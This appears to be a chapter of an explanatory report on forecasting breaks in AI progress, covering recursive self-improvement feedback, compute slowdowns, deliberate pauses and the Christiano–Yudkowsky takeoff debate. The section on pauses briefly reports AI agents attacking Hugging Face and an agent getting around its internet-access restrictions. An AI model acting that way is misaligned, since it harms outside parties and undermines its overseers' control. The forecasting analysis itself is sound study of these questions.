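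A bottleneck can also end an acceleration that has already begun. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a growth spurt. In the paper's example, a system needs two processes, and AI helps to improve only one. If each uses half the computing power, reducing that one's share to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. Code that already uses chips at 50 percent of their potential can become at most twice as efficient.

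Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already achieved a 33-fold speed-up over 82 steps. According to The Decoder, each further percentage point had taken them about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. The models started from a recent record, with budgets of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions. The contest had already used up many of the easy improvements, so the test is weaker evidence about newer areas of research, where more may be left.

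### How strong the feedback was in September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, tried to measure whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. By this they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Full automation of AI research would not guarantee this, because new ideas might become harder to find faster than AI systems became better at finding them. Their condition is a product of three terms:

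r × (response of research effort to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to efficiency) > 1.

They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and data from Epoch AI imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent.

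The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI sped up programmers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate the benefit and total research output rises less than individual productivity.

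The conclusion is sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency ranging from 1.5-fold, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold, for all stages of development together. One estimate for the initial training of the largest models is 2.5-fold. If research inputs still triple, a 2.5-fold gain would put r at about 0.83 and raise the threshold to about 18 percent per point. A tenfold gain would put r at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 or 8 percent, below the 9 percent they calculated. The conclusion also depends on how fast the index rose. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 over seven months, which is a gain of about 14 percent per point if the index rose at 15 points a year, but only 7 percent if it rose at the 29 points a year that METR later estimated.

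Feedback below the threshold can still produce a large change of slope. On the economists' central figures, the three terms multiply to about 0.56, so each gain in efficiency leads to a second gain 0.56 times as large, a third 0.31 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original. If outside inputs kept growing as before, this feedback could eventually more than double the rate of progress without becoming self-sustaining. METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast is therefore compatible with feedback below the threshold.

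In a research note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are most uncertain about how better AI affects the rate of algorithmic progress. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add that progress in one area of research can raise productivity in others, which can offset diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues left such wider loops out of their calibration, including the one in which better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips. They expect these loops to be slower.

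Acceleration might also stay narrow. An AI system could become excellent at improving algorithms, where a program can check the result, without improving much at work that is hard to score. The rate of AI research would then break from its trend while AI's effect on the economy stayed on trend.

### The companies' own figures

AI companies hold most of the data needed to measure this feedback, and they choose what to publish. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview of Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also cite the company's comparisons of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64 percent of the time in April 2026,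 up from 50 percent for models from 2025.

Most of OpenAI's figures measure how much its researchers use AI. In July 2026, the company reported that the share of its research computing going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

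All of these figures show rapid adoption, but most measure code or spending rather than research progress. If writing code had taken 30 percent of a researcher's time and AI did all of it instantly, research would go only 1.4 times as fast. The comparison of research decisions comes closer to measuring research progress, but 64 percent is a modest lead over people.

Naam found that the time horizon on real research work inside OpenAI grew slowly from June to October 2026, which is a serious objection to reading these figures as an acceleration. The finding covers one company and a few months, so it doesn't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic. But if research tasks had been getting easier for AI as fast as spending on AI rose, Naam should have found much faster growth.

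Measured against the six conditions, an upward break from feedback has a plausible cause. Outsiders have only part of the existing information about it, and economists disagree about which model is right. A forecaster can say what would cause the break, but the error in the estimates is as large as the distance to the threshold.

### Slower growth in computing power

A shortage of chips, electricity or money could cause a downward break. Genewein and colleagues split the yearly growth of effective compute into three factors. Investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, computing power per dollar 1.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Investment growth is the least sustainable of the three, because at that rate spending would be nearly 100 times as high after five years.

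How much a halt in investment growth would slow AI depends on what drives algorithmic progress. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year and would take 1.6 times as long to double. If algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments, it would slow too. If it slowed in the same proportion as the growth of computing power, effective compute would take 3.3 times as long to double. A measure that had been doubling every seven months would double every 11 months in the first case and every 23 months in the last.

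Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the second assumption in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They observe that the time horizon and computing power for AI research each grew at a constant rate up to 2025. If time horizon depends only on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through computing power spent on experiments, then the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power.

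They applied this to OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget, which follows the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. The forecast date for a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability moved from 2029 to 2033, and the date for 80 percent reliability was seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the doublings needed to reach them come after the slowdown. If each doubling after the slowdown took 14 months instead of seven, a milestone three doublings past it would arrive 21 months late, and one eight doublings past it would arrive 56 months late.

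To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI systems of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Systems in the same family share the same algorithms. As the model predicts, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, over about four orders of magnitude. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

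More recent data are harder to reconcile with strict proportionality. METR's doubling time fell from 196 days over the whole period to 131 days for models since 2023, so computing power should also have grown about 1.5 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues note that little data exists on training compute after 2024, so nobody outside the companies can check whether it did. The model also assumes there is no feedback of the kind that could produce an upward break. If AI systems could improve algorithms without more chips, progress might continue through the slowdown.

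A slowdown of this kind is easier to foresee than feedback. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so a shortage of them is visible in advance, and companies publish or leak their spending plans. The date is still uncertain because plans change. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

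### Breaks that people decide on

People can also slow AI on purpose. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Extrapolating benchmark scores could not have predicted either pause. A forecaster could have said that a serious incident would make a pause more likely, but not when the incident would happen.

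A temporary pause may do little to a long-term trend. If the time horizon doubles every four months, and all progress stops for two weeks and then resumes at the same rate, the time horizon ends up about 8 percent shorter than it would have been. A six-month halt would set it back by one and a half doublings. Only a lasting restriction, or a pause that makes companies permanently more cautious, would change the growth rate.

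Such decisions may themselves be responses to forecasts. Castle and colleagues point out that a trusted warning of a break leads people to act, and if they prevent the break, the warning looks wrong. They compare this to a driver who avoids an accident by making an emergency stop soon after having the brakes repaired. No driver would then complain that the repair was unnecessary. A forecast of a dangerous acceleration in AI would be hard to score for the same reason, unless the forecaster specified what would happen if nobody intervened.

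### Christiano and Yudkowsky on visible precursors

Forecasters who agree that feedback matters can still disagree about how much warning it would give. Paul Christiano expects AI to transform the economy through a fast but gradual acceleration. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects an abrupt change. He popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, extending an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. The two debated the question at length in late 2021.

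Christiano argues that someone will probably build an AI system that speeds up research twofold before anyone builds one that speeds it up a hundredfold, because many well-funded groups are competing to find such gains. The weaker system would already be valuable, so companies would deploy it and people would see its effects on revenue and research. A large jump would require everyone to have overlooked something that suddenly worked very well.

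Yudkowsky thinks important abilities can depend on such a threshold. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built a civilisation. His other example is a nuclear pile, where each fission sets off on average slightly less than one more, until a small change raises that number above one and the reaction grows by itself. He doubted that the economy would give much warning, because regulation and slow adoption could keep AI's effect on output small until very late.

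The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues shows how both could be partly right. Growth is hardly faster when the product of the three terms is just above 1 than when it is just below, which favours Christiano. But if the response of research to AI ability rose steeply as the last human tasks disappeared, the product could go from 0.6 to well above 1 within a few generations of models, leaving little time to react.

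Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find bets because both expected most existing trends to continue for some years. Christiano's view implied fewer large surprises, while Yudkowsky allowed for more but did not predict which abilities would jump. The outcome that would most clearly prove Yudkowsky right would also come too late for a bet on it to be paid.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI system would be able to win a gold medal by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported solving five of the six problems, a gold-medal score. Because Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability Christiano had, someone who had thought the two equally credible should now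 favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on this evidence alone.

The bet is weaker evidence about how abruptly AI will transform the world. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. Since he gave a gold medal an 8 percent chance overall, this implies that he thought it about 13 percent likely if takeoff would be abrupt and 6 percent likely if it would be gradual, so he considered it unlikely either way. There was also a precursor in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems came within one point of a gold medal, although they took much longer than the contest allows. The gold medal was a surprise relative to forecasts from 2021 and 2022, but by the summer of 2025 a forecaster who had followed the results could reasonably have expected it.

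### Planning for breaks in both directions

Since no one can yet date a break from its causes, a long-term forecast should give some probability to both an acceleration and a slowdown. In the earlier example, a one-year project is 7.4 doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.6. A forecaster might give a 60 percent chance to a doubling time of four months, 20 percent to two months and 20 percent to ten months (invented numbers). Reaching the one-year project would then take 30, 15 or 74 months, respectively. The median stays at 30 months, but the average rises to 36, because a slowdown can add any number of months while an acceleration can save at most 30.

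The weights are a matter of judgment, but some people have estimated the upward side. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. Both groups answered before the acceleration that METR reported in 2026, so their estimates would probably be higher now.

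A planner can also decide in advance which observations should prompt a new plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest reviewing plans that assume advanced AI is far off if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. They think AI's contribution to AI research is the most relevant early sign of a possible discontinuity, and that companies are best placed to track it. They suggest that companies agree on common measures or that governments help them share information, because each company has reasons not to publish such data alone.

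Both triggers need sharper definitions. Redwood Research's evidence suggests that AI has already met the first for large software tasks that are easy to check, but not for projects whose results are hard to judge. Whether the second has been met depends on what counts as automation. Anthropic had passed 50 percent as measured by the share of code AI wrote, but code is only part of research. If planners leave these terms undefined, they can argue after the event that the trigger has not been met.

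Planners need distant forecasts less when they can easily change their plans. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who worked as a military weather forecaster in the Second World War, recalled that statisticians found the month-ahead forecasts no better than chance. The forecasters asked to stop making them, and were told that the general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning.

If changing course costs nothing, a planner needs only tomorrow's forecast, because each later day will get its own forecast the day before. Distant forecasts become more useful when sudden changes are expensive. Suppose the cost of an adjustment rises with the square of its size. Expanding a safety team by eight people in one year then costs 64 units, while adding two a year for four years costs 16, so early warning saves 48. Even so, economists have shown in a model with costs of this kind that short-range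 accuracy can be worth much more than long-range accuracy. The planner gets a new short-range forecast every period and can adjust each time, even when the distant future is very uncertain.

The result doesn't apply to decisions that people can't revise, such as where to build a power station that will run for 40 years. It also requires forecasts to arrive often enough. With a doubling time of four months, a measure of AI ability grows eightfold between yearly reviews. If the doubling time fell to two months, the measure would grow 64-fold. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators continuously, because annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s.
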